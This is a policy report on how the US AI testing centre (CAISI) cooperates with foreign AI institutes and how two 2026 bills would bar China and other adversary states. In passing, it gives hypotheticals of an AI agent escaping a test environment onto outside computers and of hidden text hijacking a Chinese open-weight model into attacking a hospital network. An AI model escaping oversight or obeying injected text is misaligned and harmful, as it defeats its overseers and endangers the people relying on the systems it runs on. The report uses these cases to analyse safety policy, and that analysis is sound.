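# Cooperation between national AI institutes and the exclusion of foreign adversaries

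## National AI institutes, what they exchange, and who counts as an adversary

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and develops guidance or standards for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now has ten members, including the European Union, who compare methods and run joint tests. Bills now before the US Congress would give the American institute a legal mandate to work with foreign counterparts, but would limit or forbid work with adversary states. China matters most because no other state on the American lists of adversaries has AI companies near the frontier. The protection and drawbacks of such a restriction depend on what the institutes share and which states the law counts as adversaries.

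The American institute has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to reflect the Trump administration's move from AI safety towards rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Much of the writing about it predates that change, so CAISI remains the more convenient name.

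### What an institute does

Much of the work is evaluation. Staff give a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, under fixed conditions and score what it does. If they test before release, the developer can still fix a weakness or hold the model back. Testing after release can catch later changes, such as an update or a way users have found around the safeguards. CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for both kinds of testing, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

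The same model can score well or badly on the same questions depending on how long it may reason, which tools it has, how many tries it gets and how the grader treats a partly correct answer. Institutes therefore also work on measurement science, the study of how to get valid, reproducible results. A recurring problem is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. An evaluator who does this poorly may report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test failed to bring it out. NIST AI 800-3, a publication from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, argues that evaluators should explicitly state the statistical model behind their analysis.

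The same bodies often work on both evaluations and technical standards. An evaluation produces a finding about one system at one time, whereas a standard sets out how anyone should build, test or describe a whole class of products. Recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization issue standards, which may stay in force for years. Much of what institutes write is voluntary guidance, which falls between the two. For example, CAISI is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains at a task by using an AI system. Companies can ignore such guidance, but a later standard can draw on it.

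Institutes mostly need a developer's permission to test its models. A leading company usually keeps its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on its own servers, and no federal statute requires it to give government testers access to an unreleased model. The centre's official remit is therefore to establish "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The European Union is the main exception, since its AI Act lets the European Commission require access to general-purpose models. Where testing is voluntary, companies have an indirect say over cooperation abroad, because a company that feared its secrets would reach a foreign institute could share less with its own country's institute.

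Testers need no such permission for open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. A ban on cooperation with China would stop American testers from sharing findings with Chinese testers, but it would not affect these evaluations.

### CAISI at the end of 2026

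On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The centre's third name uses the new term, but its work looks much the same. In June 2025 Lutnick instructed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, instructions restated in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The remit still includes both tasks, as well as unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity,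 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

CAISI's remit is also competitive. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors. It represents US interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, and it works with NIST staff towards "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed tracking the competition with China among the centre's focus areas. A stated aim of its membership of the Network is to counter "authoritarian influence". Foreign partners are therefore working with a fellow tester that also advocates for its own country's industry.

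CAISI is a small body for this much work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The British institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's current one, according to an Associated Press calculation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

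Its leadership has been unsettled too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. It still publishes guidance, including the uplift draft and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

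It is unclear exactly who now directs CAISI. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information on 12 October. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months before. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the reporting line was informal. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), a separate White House task force under Jay Clayton,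 the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its findings should therefore arrive in early 2027.

CAISI still rests on executive decisions, not a statute. The commerce secretary renamed it in 2025 and could presumably also redirect its foreign work. The House bill would put the centre into law for the first time and would also limit its foreign partners.

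### What institutes can give one another

Institutes can exchange six kinds of things, listed here roughly from least to most sensitive: published methods, unpublished test sets and tools, results on named models, confidential company information, incident warnings, and people.

Published methods are the simplest case, because a tester in Beijing can read them as easily as one in Ottawa. The Network completed its first best-practice document in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the document's guidance on choosing a benchmark, keeping two evaluations comparable, improving elicitation and deciding what to log. Exclusion keeps outsiders only from the discussions in which members wrote the document, though those discussions may be more useful than the text.

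Test sets are different, because publishing them can ruin them. The Canadian institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but using "selective disclosure" for the rest. Evaluators would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, along with what they have learned about breaking a model's safeguards. One reason is misuse, since a good set of questions about making a weapon is partly a guide to making it. The other is contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data. A model can then score well because it has seen the answers, and the test stops measuring ability. This risk also applies to sharing with allies, since careless handling would spoil a test as thoroughly as theft by a hostile state.

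CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of results on a named model. A headline score reveals little, but the detailed record behind it may show which attacks got past the safeguards and how often, which is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the problem. How sensitive the results are also depends on whose model it is. An American institute has far more reason to be careful with the weaknesses of a model that American agencies use than to protect a Chinese company's reputation.

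Institutes get confidential company information mainly by testing models before release. Under its agreement with Google DeepMind, for example, CAISI can learn about a new model's capabilities before the company's competitors do. The information belongs to the company, so an institute would normally need the company's consent to share it, even with a close ally. The need for consent probably limits cooperation between allies more than any list of adversaries does.

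Incident warnings do not fit the ranking well. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Suppose a developer notifies its government that an AI agent has escaped a test environment and is running on outside computers, and the government alerts its counterparts abroad. The full technical account might expose an unrepaired flaw, but a two-line alert need not. The government may well want a rival to receive that alert, since the agent could be running on the rival's computers next.

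Exchanges of people are the hardest to limit. When the American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, they said that they would explore exchanges of personnel, also called secondments. A document contains only what its author chose to write down, and an institute can redact it before sharing it. A tester who spends six months in another institute learns which approaches failed, which surprising results the staff distrust, how to get difficult software running and whom to telephone at each company. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working beside someone and could not fully write down. The visitor takes it home, and the host institute cannot take it back. Because secondment transfers this knowledge, it is also one of the quickest ways to build up a new institute in a friendly country. A rule on talent exchange therefore governs a form of cooperation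 that is both the most useful and the riskiest.

### Which states US law counts as adversaries

Congress and federal agencies have drawn up several lists of adversaries, each for its own purpose, and the drafters of a new bill usually pick one by cross-reference. The June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) defines "foreign adversary" as a "covered nation" under section 4872(f)(2) of title 10 of the US Code.

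Congress enacted Section 4872 in 2018 to stop the Defense Department from buying certain magnets, tungsten and other strategic materials that come from hostile countries. The current text, as given in PolicyRisk's *§4872 Acquisition of Sensitive Materials From Non-allied Foreign Nations*, covers North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, the same four nations as in the U.S. Code (2022).

The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of foreign adversaries for its rules on information and communications technology. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 791.4 Determination of foreign adversaries* listed the same four states, plus Cuba and the "Maduro Regime", which refers to the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro rather than Venezuela itself. It specifies that China includes Hong Kong and Macau.

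Other statutes have different lists. A provision on optical glass in title 10 of the U.S. Code also uses the term "covered nation" but adds Belarus. Section 4589 of title 50 has a list of "countries of concern" that closely resembles the Commerce Department's.

| | Section 4872 (House bill) | Commerce Department list | Optical glass provision | Section 4589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | yes | yes | yes | yes |
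| Russia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Iran | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| North Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cuba | no | yes | no | yes |
| Belarus | no | no | yes | no |
| Venezuela | no | Maduro only | no | under Maduro |

If Cuba's government founded an AI institute and proposed a joint test, the House definition would not prevent CAISI from taking part, though other US sanctions on Cuba might. If the drafters had used the Commerce list instead, the bar would apply. Hong Kong is part of the People's Republic, so the wording of section 4872 probably covers a Hong Kong laboratory too, but only the Commerce list and section 4589 address Hong Kong expressly.

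The lists also change in different ways. The commerce secretary can add or remove a name at any time, without public comment and with immediate effect on publication, but only an Act of Congress can change section 4872. A bar based on section 4872 is therefore more stable, and no administration could drop China from the definition as a concession in negotiations. But the definition is part of a procurement law. If Congress added a country to restrict purchases of its tungsten, CAISI would lose that country's institute as a partner, perhaps without anyone having considered that effect.

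Section 4872 also lets the defense secretary waive the ban on a purchase by determining in writing that national security requires it, and it exempts electronic devices and some recycled magnets. These provisions belong to the rule on buying metals. They do not carry over to a bill that borrows only the definition of "covered nation", so any flexibility in the rule for AI institutes has to be written into the bill.

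## The House bill: cooperation with every institute except those in adversary states

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and set a fixed rule for its cooperation with foreign institutes. Under subsection (h), the centre's director may "share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with a "center or institute similar to the Center" in another country. This does not apply to institutes "located in a foreign adversary", which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The quoted wording comes from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text that the committee adopted with a few additions on 25 June 2026.

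### What the words cover

Under subsection (h), the director "may" cooperate but doesn't have to, so no ally can count on cooperation. A director could leave the Network or stop sending test results to London without breaking the law. The subsection applies only to the director and neither empowers nor restricts the State Department, the White House or the rest of NIST.

The bill does not define "similar to the Center". The centre would test AI systems, measure their risks and help NIST develop voluntary standards, but it would have no power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work, so it clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the European Union's AI Office does, because it enforces the AI Act and the EU is not a country, although the office is in Belgium. The exception is vague for the same reason. A Chinese ministry, university laboratory or AI company is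 arguably not "similar to the Center", in which case subsection (h) neither allows nor excludes contact with it, and the director would need authority from somewhere else.

The "located in" test depends only on where an institute is, regardless of who funds it, who controls it or its staff's citizenship. The Commerce Department's rules on information technology go further and cover people and firms that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, wherever they are. The House test is easier to apply because CAISI would not have to investigate every partner's ownership, but it is also easier to get around, since an institute could open an office elsewhere.

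### Whether the exception forbids contact

Under the exception, the permission "does not apply" to institutes in adversary states, but the exception does not expressly forbid the director from dealing with them. At the same meeting, members of the same committee chose a firmer rule for a bill on documenting AI models. An amendment to that bill by Rep. Daniel Webster "prohibits" foreign countries of concern from taking part in a pilot programme, according to the House Science Committee's summary.

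If the exception only withholds a permission, a director could look for authority elsewhere. CAISI has no statute of its own today, yet it belongs to the Network and has an agreement with the British institute, so NIST's existing powers must allow such cooperation. For example, NIST's founding law lets it support foreign scientists who work in its laboratories. H.R. 9363 repeals none of these powers. It also adds a catch-all duty to take "any other action" that the director finds necessary for the centre's activities, which include measuring the risks of AI systems. A director who needed a Chinese institute's data to measure a risk could argue that the catch-all covers requesting it.

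Government lawyers would probably resist that argument. Courts tend to assume that a specific provision overrides a general one and that Congress intends all its words to have an effect. If the catch-all covered Chinese institutes, the exception would have no effect. The argument from NIST's older powers is somewhat stronger, because Congress would have left those laws in place. But a lawyer could still reply that Congress would be unlikely to grant the director a permission the director already had.

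Under the most likely reading, CAISI could not run a programme of exchanges with a Chinese institute, while the rest of NIST and the government would keep their current powers. Whether CAISI could send a single message is less clear. Hardly anyone outside government could sue over one, because a court would require the plaintiff to show a concrete injury. In practice, cautious agency lawyers and fear of Congress at the next budget would therefore set the limit, and both would push CAISI to treat the exception as a ban.

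### What the text leaves out

The bill gives no official the power to waive the exception, even in an emergency or for a project that plainly serves American interests. The exception also applies to every subject. It covers a list of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, which could help an attacker, as well as advice on stopping an AI agent from escaping a test environment, which could hardly hurt anyone.

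The permission to cooperate is just as broad. A new institute in Belarus, a close ally of Russia, would qualify on the same terms as Britain's, because Belarus is not on the list of foreign adversaries that the bill borrows. The director could refuse to work with it, but the bill sets no criteria for choosing partners, such as good security or a record of keeping secrets.

The bill also has no rule for vetting individuals. The 2024 version required the centre to follow two sets of research-security provisions, which cover foreign talent-recruitment programmes and the disclosure of researchers' funding. The 2026 text drops that requirement. Those laws still apply to those they already cover, but the bill does not connect them to talent exchanges.

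The bill also does not limit how a partner may use or share what it receives. Intelligence agencies usually follow a "third-party rule", under which the recipient of a secret needs the originator's consent to pass it on. CAISI could include such a rule in its agreements with other institutes, but H.R. 9363 would not require it to.

The bill also provides little oversight of foreign engagement. The director must consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies when carrying out the duties in subsection (c), but this requirement does not cover foreign engagement, which is in subsection (h). The State Department is not among the bodies named. The annual report to Congress must cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and the state of competition with adversaries. It need not describe what the centre gave to foreign institutes or received from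 them, so Congress might never learn whether the exchanges were worthwhile or whether something had leaked.

### How the clause fits with the rest of the bill

The bill would require CAISI to evaluate important AI systems from adversary states and compare their capabilities with those of American systems. CAISI would have to do this without the developers' help, because a developer can agree to voluntary testing only if it is "not located in a foreign adversary". A Chinese company therefore could not use that process to hand over a model before release. The limit serves a security purpose, since the agreements can include classified evaluations and a developer learns something about any test it helps to run. But it also means that CAISI would usually see a Chinese model no earlier than everyone else. The 16 June draft, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), does not contain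 this limit, but the replacement text dated 22 June does.

The limit may also affect institutes, because the bill applies it to any "covered entity", a term that includes organisations with a demonstrated ability to evaluate advanced systems as well as those that build them. The British institute seems to fit that definition, so it could sign a testing agreement. The limit would prevent a Chinese institute with the same skills from signing one, so this part of the bill does not provide another way to arrange a joint test with a Chinese institute.

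Under the confidentiality rule, information that covered entities give the director is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and the director may not publish it without the provider's consent. An allied institute that counted as a covered entity could therefore share an unpublished test with CAISI without risking its release through a public records request.

The bill gives American companies less protection when their information goes abroad. It bars any "Federal, State, local, or Tribal government" from using a company's information to regulate it, but it does not bar foreign governments. If CAISI passed a company's safety data to the EU's AI Office, the bill would not stop the office from using the data in an enforcement case. The consent rule might not apply either, because sending data to another institute in confidence is arguably not making it public. The federal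 Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority, but a lawyer could argue that subsection (h) provides that authority. Companies would probably write limits on foreign sharing into their testing agreements.

Staff and money would limit exchanges as well. The commerce secretary could hire ordinary staff as needed, but could appoint only 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules, with pay up to the vice president's salary. Sending one of these experts to London for six months would remove about 7% of the group. Hosting visitors from abroad would be more attractive, at least if their own governments kept paying them. The bill only authorises the $20 million a year, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. With so few people, CAISI has much to gain from allies who can run part of a test or share software that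 already works.

The whole section, including the adversary exception, would expire five years after enactment. CAISI would then again rely on NIST's general powers.

### Five cases

#### An urgent warning to Beijing

Suppose CAISI's testers find that a short piece of hidden text can make a popular Chinese open-weight model attack the hospital network it runs on. The people best placed to repair the model are in Beijing, but subsection (h) does not authorize the director to alert the Chinese institute.

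The director could publish the finding, because the bill allows the centre to publish its evaluations, but attackers would read it too. The director might be able to telephone the developer, since a company is not an institute similar to the centre, but would again need authority from elsewhere. The bill also lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would be the safest course. Subsection (h) does not restrict officials there, so they could use diplomats or an incident channel.

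The warning would therefore probably reach Beijing, but later and with less technical detail. A Chinese engineer who could not reproduce the flaw would have to send questions back through the same officials. A companion bill, H.R. 9333, might help with less urgent flaws. According to the House Science Committee, it would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. Chinese testers could read any public part of the database.

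#### A multilateral meeting with a Chinese institute present

If Singapore held a workshop on measuring dangerous capabilities and invited CAISI along with the British and Chinese institutes, nothing in the bill would forbid CAISI's staff to attend. Presenting published work would reveal nothing new, but presenting an unpublished result would share it with the Chinese institute as well as the British one.

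The bill has no exemption for multilateral meetings, so a careful lawyer would probably let CAISI staff attend but clear them to share only published material. The host could then reduce the American contribution by inviting a Chinese institute. Meetings of standards bodies should be easier, because the bill separately directs CAISI to support NIST's work on standards. A joint testing exercise would be the hardest, since running a test together is collaboration on any reading of the bill. CAISI would have to stay out or ask for a separate round without the Chinese participant.

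#### An ally that forwards shared results

If CAISI gave test results to an allied institute and that institute sent them to Beijing, neither would have violated subsection (h). An American statute cannot easily bind a foreign government, and this one does not require CAISI to obtain a promise of secrecy first. The director could rely only on the terms of the agreement and the freedom to stop sharing. A director who knew in advance that the ally would forward the results would be harder to defend, because sharing them would look like using the ally to evade the exception.

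Information could also travel the other way, from a Chinese institute to CAISI through an ally. If a Chinese institute told its Singaporean counterpart about a new failure in a model, the Singaporean institute could tell CAISI, which could accept the information because it came from Singapore. This would be useful in an emergency, but CAISI would depend on the ally's account and could not easily check how the Chinese testers had obtained their result.

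#### A Chinese citizen on secondment from an allied institute

Under subsection (h), a Chinese citizen who works for the Canadian institute could come to CAISI, but a British citizen who works for an institute in Beijing could not, because the bill considers the institute's location and not the visitor's nationality. For many purposes, the employer is the better guide to whose interests a visitor serves. But a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, especially if their families are still at home, and a test based on location misses that risk.

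The Canadian institute's employee would still need a visa and would have to pass NIST's own screening. Export control law treats releasing technical information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so CAISI might need a licence before showing the visitor certain information. Whether the secondment was worthwhile might depend more on these rules than on H.R. 9363, because a tester who could not see the interesting systems would learn and contribute little.

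#### A Chinese body's office in Singapore

If a Chinese institute opened an office in Singapore, which is not an adversary, a literal reading of the bill could allow CAISI to work with that office. The better reading is probably that the office is part of its parent institute in China, and so it is excluded. That argument is much weaker if the Chinese government funded a separate foundation with its own Singaporean directors, because the foundation would be its own institute. A test of ownership or control, like the Commerce Department's, would cover both arrangements.

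The location test can also exclude too much. If an international institute had its headquarters in Shanghai, the exception would apply even if most of its members were American allies. The director could decline to cooperate in the Singapore case, but subsection (h) would forbid cooperation in the Shanghai case.

### From the 2024 bill to the committee vote

The exclusion is new in the 2026 House bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an earlier version, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, with three colleagues in September 2024. Its centre could engage with international standards organisations, multilateral organisations (which the 2026 bill does not name) and relevant bodies "among allies and partners". The earlier version had no exclusion clause or list of adversaries, though a centre that followed the text closely would have had little reason to approach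 China.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared that bill with its Senate counterpart, which would have kept China out of alliances until it met certain conditions. The institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) called "allies and partners" ambiguous but preferred the House wording because it left room for cautious engagement. It suggested letting the director decide whether to hold technical dialogues with China on critical safety issues. H.R. 9363 instead gives the director no discretion over China, although it gives complete discretion over allies.

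When the committee debated the 2024 bill, members mentioned foreign institutes mostly as a reason to spend more. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024), Rep. Haley Stevens pointed out that Britain had put over $100 million into its institute and Canada had pledged $50 million, compared with the bill's $10 million. She then withdrew an amendment on funding. Rep. Zoe Lofgren objected to renaming the American institute because it could cause confusion at home and abroad. Obernolte wanted the United States to remain the leader in AI testing standards. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, with amendments on privacy and labour organisations, but it never became law.

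Obernolte announced in January 2026 that he would try again to put CAISI into law, MeriTalk reported. On 4 June he and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger, 269-page draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Its approach to foreign partners resembled the Senate's. The Energy Department and NIST would form coalitions with like-minded governments, "expressly excluding China", in the words of FedScoop.

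The separate bill on CAISI followed within two weeks. According to the official record, Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four cosponsors, including the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The 16 June draft already contained the foreign clause in its present form. It also required the centre to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The replacement text drops that requirement and makes the publication of evaluations optional, which affects what outsiders can learn.

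On 25 June the committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how AI systems reach their results, and a duty to assess AI that does AI research on its own. Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million a year and lifting the cap on experts. Roll Call reported that he withdrew both amendments because he accepted that nobody yet knew the right figures. Foushee withdrew a proposal on child safety, and Lofgren withdrew one on appropriations. Neither the majority's record nor the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists any amendment on foreign engagement.

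The sponsors gave little public explanation for the clause. Babin's opening statement covered Chinese investment in AI, American leadership and the need to fund the centre properly, but not cooperation with foreign institutes. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that members had considered cases like the five above. They may have thought the exception too obvious to debate.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

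In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. The bill has very little time to become law on its own, because it would need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A quicker route is the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and to which members often attach unrelated measures. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including ones on water projects and forests and a final one called "Other Matters". A law on CAISI could fit there, and negotiators could change the foreign clause before including it.

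If Congress does not enact H.R. 9363 in some form by 3 January, the bill lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* lapsed this way, and AGORA lists it as defunct. The exception would probably return in any new version, since it stayed the same through the June drafts and no committee member tried to change it.

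## The Senate bill: coalitions of like-minded governments and a conditional bar on China

S. 3952 would also put CAISI into law, but its provisions on foreign cooperation mainly concern alliances between governments. H.R. 9363 would let one director work with any institute outside four countries, whereas the Senate bill would tell senior officials to build coalitions, set entry conditions for every member, and keep China out until it passes a test about trade. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 26 February 2026 with one other Republican and two Democrats (U.S. Senate, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Like the House bill, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

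### What the coalitions would do

Section 111 says the head of NIST "shall seek to form alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments. This wording requires the effort, whereas H.R. 9363 only permits it. A NIST head who neglected foreign ties would be ignoring the law, but one who tried to form coalitions and failed would not.

The coalitions would work mostly on standards and technology protection. They would support industry-led standards, press international bodies to adopt American technical standards, and counter the influence of foreign adversaries. They would also share data and expertise for research, set up channels between governments, agree on ways to secure AI models against hackers, and coordinate measures against technology theft.

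The list does not include joint tests of dangerous capabilities or warnings about incidents. Testing appears elsewhere in the bill, among CAISI's own functions, which include supporting red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and coordinating test environments with "allies and international partners". CAISI could therefore continue the Network's joint tests without waiting for a coalition to form.

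### Who could join

The bill does not define "like-minded". Officials would instead write "technology trust criteria", which must ensure that partners have a "high level of scientific and technological advancement" and support the World Trade Organization's (WTO) principles for international standards, such as transparency, openness and consensus. Partners must also have sufficient intellectual property protections, safety standards and approaches to managing risk, and must develop and coordinate research security measures and export controls relevant to AI.

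The condition on export controls would probably be the hardest for partners to meet. A country can take part in the Network by running a competent institute, but to join one of these coalitions its government would have to bring its rules on selling sensitive technology abroad at least partly into line with those of other governments. "Coordinate" could mean anything from holding a yearly meeting to copying American licence rules. Singapore, which trades heavily with China, might agree to a meeting but not to the licence rules. The condition does make sense for security, because if CAISI gave a partner a tool for breaking a model's safeguards, that country's export law might be the only thing stopping a local company from reselling it abroad. H.R. 9363 has no equivalent condition.

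The criterion on scientific advancement could exclude Kenya, a founding member of the Network. Under the bill, however, section 111 does not constrain "separate engagement with emerging economies", so CAISI could still work with Kenya outside a coalition.

Openness is the hardest criterion to reconcile with excluding China. The WTO principles call for international standards bodies to be open to all WTO members, and China has been a member since December 2001. A coalition that excluded China could therefore not be an international standards body under those principles. Its members would have to agree on a position and then argue for it in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where Chinese delegates also vote.

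### The bar on China, step by step

Under S. 3952, China "is not eligible to participate" in a coalition until the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, determines that it is complying with the commitments it made when it joined the WTO. The Trade Representative must make that determination in the report on China's compliance that a 2000 law requires be sent to Congress each year.

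Once that happens, four officials must jointly send Congress a second report. They are the secretaries of commerce, energy and state, and someone the section calls only "the Director". The 2024 version used that title for the director of the White House science office, so the undefined term is probably a leftover from it. The report must cover:

- why exchanging information with the Chinese government serves US national security;
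- the risks, including the transfer of technology that could harm the United States;
- how the officials would address human rights concerns in any joint research;
- how well they could continuously monitor China's promises.

Congress would not vote on this report, and the bill sets no waiting period. Under the bill's literal wording, China would become eligible as soon as the trade representative made the finding, whatever the second report contained. Oddly, the officials must also give a "detailed justification" for cooperation, even if they think it is a bad idea.

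Even if eligible, China would still have to count as like-minded and meet the same criteria as everyone else, and the officials could refuse to admit it on those grounds.

The bar applies only "until" the finding is made, and the bill has no provision for restoring it if a later trade report finds new violations. The officials would then have to rely on the ordinary criteria to remove China from a coalition it had joined. No one can waive the bar before the finding, even for an urgent joint project.

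### Why trade, and whether China could pass

The bill gives no reason for tying AI cooperation to trade, but the coalitions' purpose suggests one. China's WTO commitments cover technical standards and intellectual property, and include a promise not to make foreign investors hand over technology in return for permission to invest. A government that broke those commitments would be a poor partner in a group that writes standards and shares research. The test also relies on an existing report from an office outside NIST, which makes it harder for an official who wants a deal with Beijing to quietly weaken the test.

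But most of China's WTO commitments, such as those on tariffs, farm imports, banking and subsidies, have nothing to do with AI. China could fully protect intellectual property and stay barred because of its grain quotas. It could also honour every commitment while its testers passed dangerous datasets to the army. Compliance with WTO rules doesn't show whether a laboratory can keep a secret, which is what CAISI would most need to know before sharing an unpublished test. The trade test is therefore a poor safeguard for shared evaluations. It makes more sense as a general judgement that China should not benefit from one international group while breaking the rules of another.

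China could in principle pass this test, whereas the exception in H.R. 9363 has no conditions for it to meet. But China is very unlikely to pass by changing its conduct. The bill makes no allowance for partial compliance, and the trade representative's reports have been critical of China under presidents of both parties. Many American complaints concern state-owned companies and industrial subsidies, which are central to how China runs its economy. A WTO ruling in China's favour would not lift the bar either, because only the American trade representative's finding counts.

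The bar could more plausibly be lifted for political reasons. The president can dismiss the trade representative, and S. 3952 sets no standard of evidence for a finding of compliance. A president who had struck a large trade deal with Beijing could press for such a finding as part of it. Because the finding would weaken the American case for tariffs on Chinese goods, a president probably wouldn't seek it for AI cooperation alone. The bar might therefore be lifted for reasons unrelated to AI, when Chinese institutes were no safer to work with than before.

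The test also gives China no reason to improve what matters for cooperation between institutes. If the condition were that Chinese testers protect shared data and let partners verify this, Beijing would at least know what to improve.

### Access to the centre's resources

The bar on coalitions applies only to China, but another provision covers the same four countries as the House bill. An entity under the "ownership, control, or influence" of one of these countries' governments "may not access any of the resources of the Center". The director would set criteria for identifying such entities.

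The definition in the U.S. Senate bill closely follows the rules on which American contractors may handle classified work. It requires that a government have the power to direct an entity's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a contract that requires access to it. This power counts even if the government has never used it, and influence over the appointment of a single board member can be enough.

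That is a strange test for a foreign AI institute. Beijing controls a Chinese state laboratory, but if the laboratory wanted only an unclassified testing tool, it could argue that no classified information was at stake. CAISI's director would probably answer that the centre also does classified work and that any access creates some risk. The director would have to settle the question in the criteria.

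The word "resources" is just as unclear. It surely covers computers, test environments and unpublished datasets. It can hardly cover guidance on a public website, because CAISI could not check who downloads it. It is harder to say whether the word covers staff time or a warning about a dangerous flaw.

Even so, the control test handles some cases better than the House bill's location test. A foundation in Singapore would be excluded if the Chinese government controlled it. An international institute in Shanghai would not be excluded just for being there, although it could meet the definition if the Chinese government chose one of its board members. The provision stops the four governments' entities from using CAISI's resources but doesn't stop CAISI from accepting a Chinese institute's data.

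### Company secrets, datasets and visiting staff

S. 3952 would also restrict cooperation with allies. When a company voluntarily gives CAISI confidential material, access "shall be limited to the private sector person and the Center". The British institute could not see the material through CAISI, and the text makes no exception if the company consents. CAISI could publish only combined information with identifying details removed. A company could still give its material directly to the British institute, and results that CAISI produced itself may fall outside the rule. The rule protects American companies more clearly than H.R. 9363 does, but it could make joint tests of unreleased models slower to arrange.

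The bill also sets a separate limit on sharing federal datasets. It would have the government choose 20 datasets to improve for training and evaluating AI systems, and would allow "no data sharing" with any country whose conduct the commerce secretary determines is harmful to US national security or foreign policy. The secretary must consult other departments, but the bill contains no fixed list of countries, so the limit could reach well beyond the four adversaries. The programme concerns "publicly available" data, and it is hard to see how the limit would work for data that anyone can download. It would matter more for restricted data that researchers use under supervision. The programme does not cover CAISI's own secret test questions.

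S. 3952 also keeps the requirement to follow existing research-security laws, which H.R. 9363 dropped. The Senate bill therefore has rules about individuals as well as governments.

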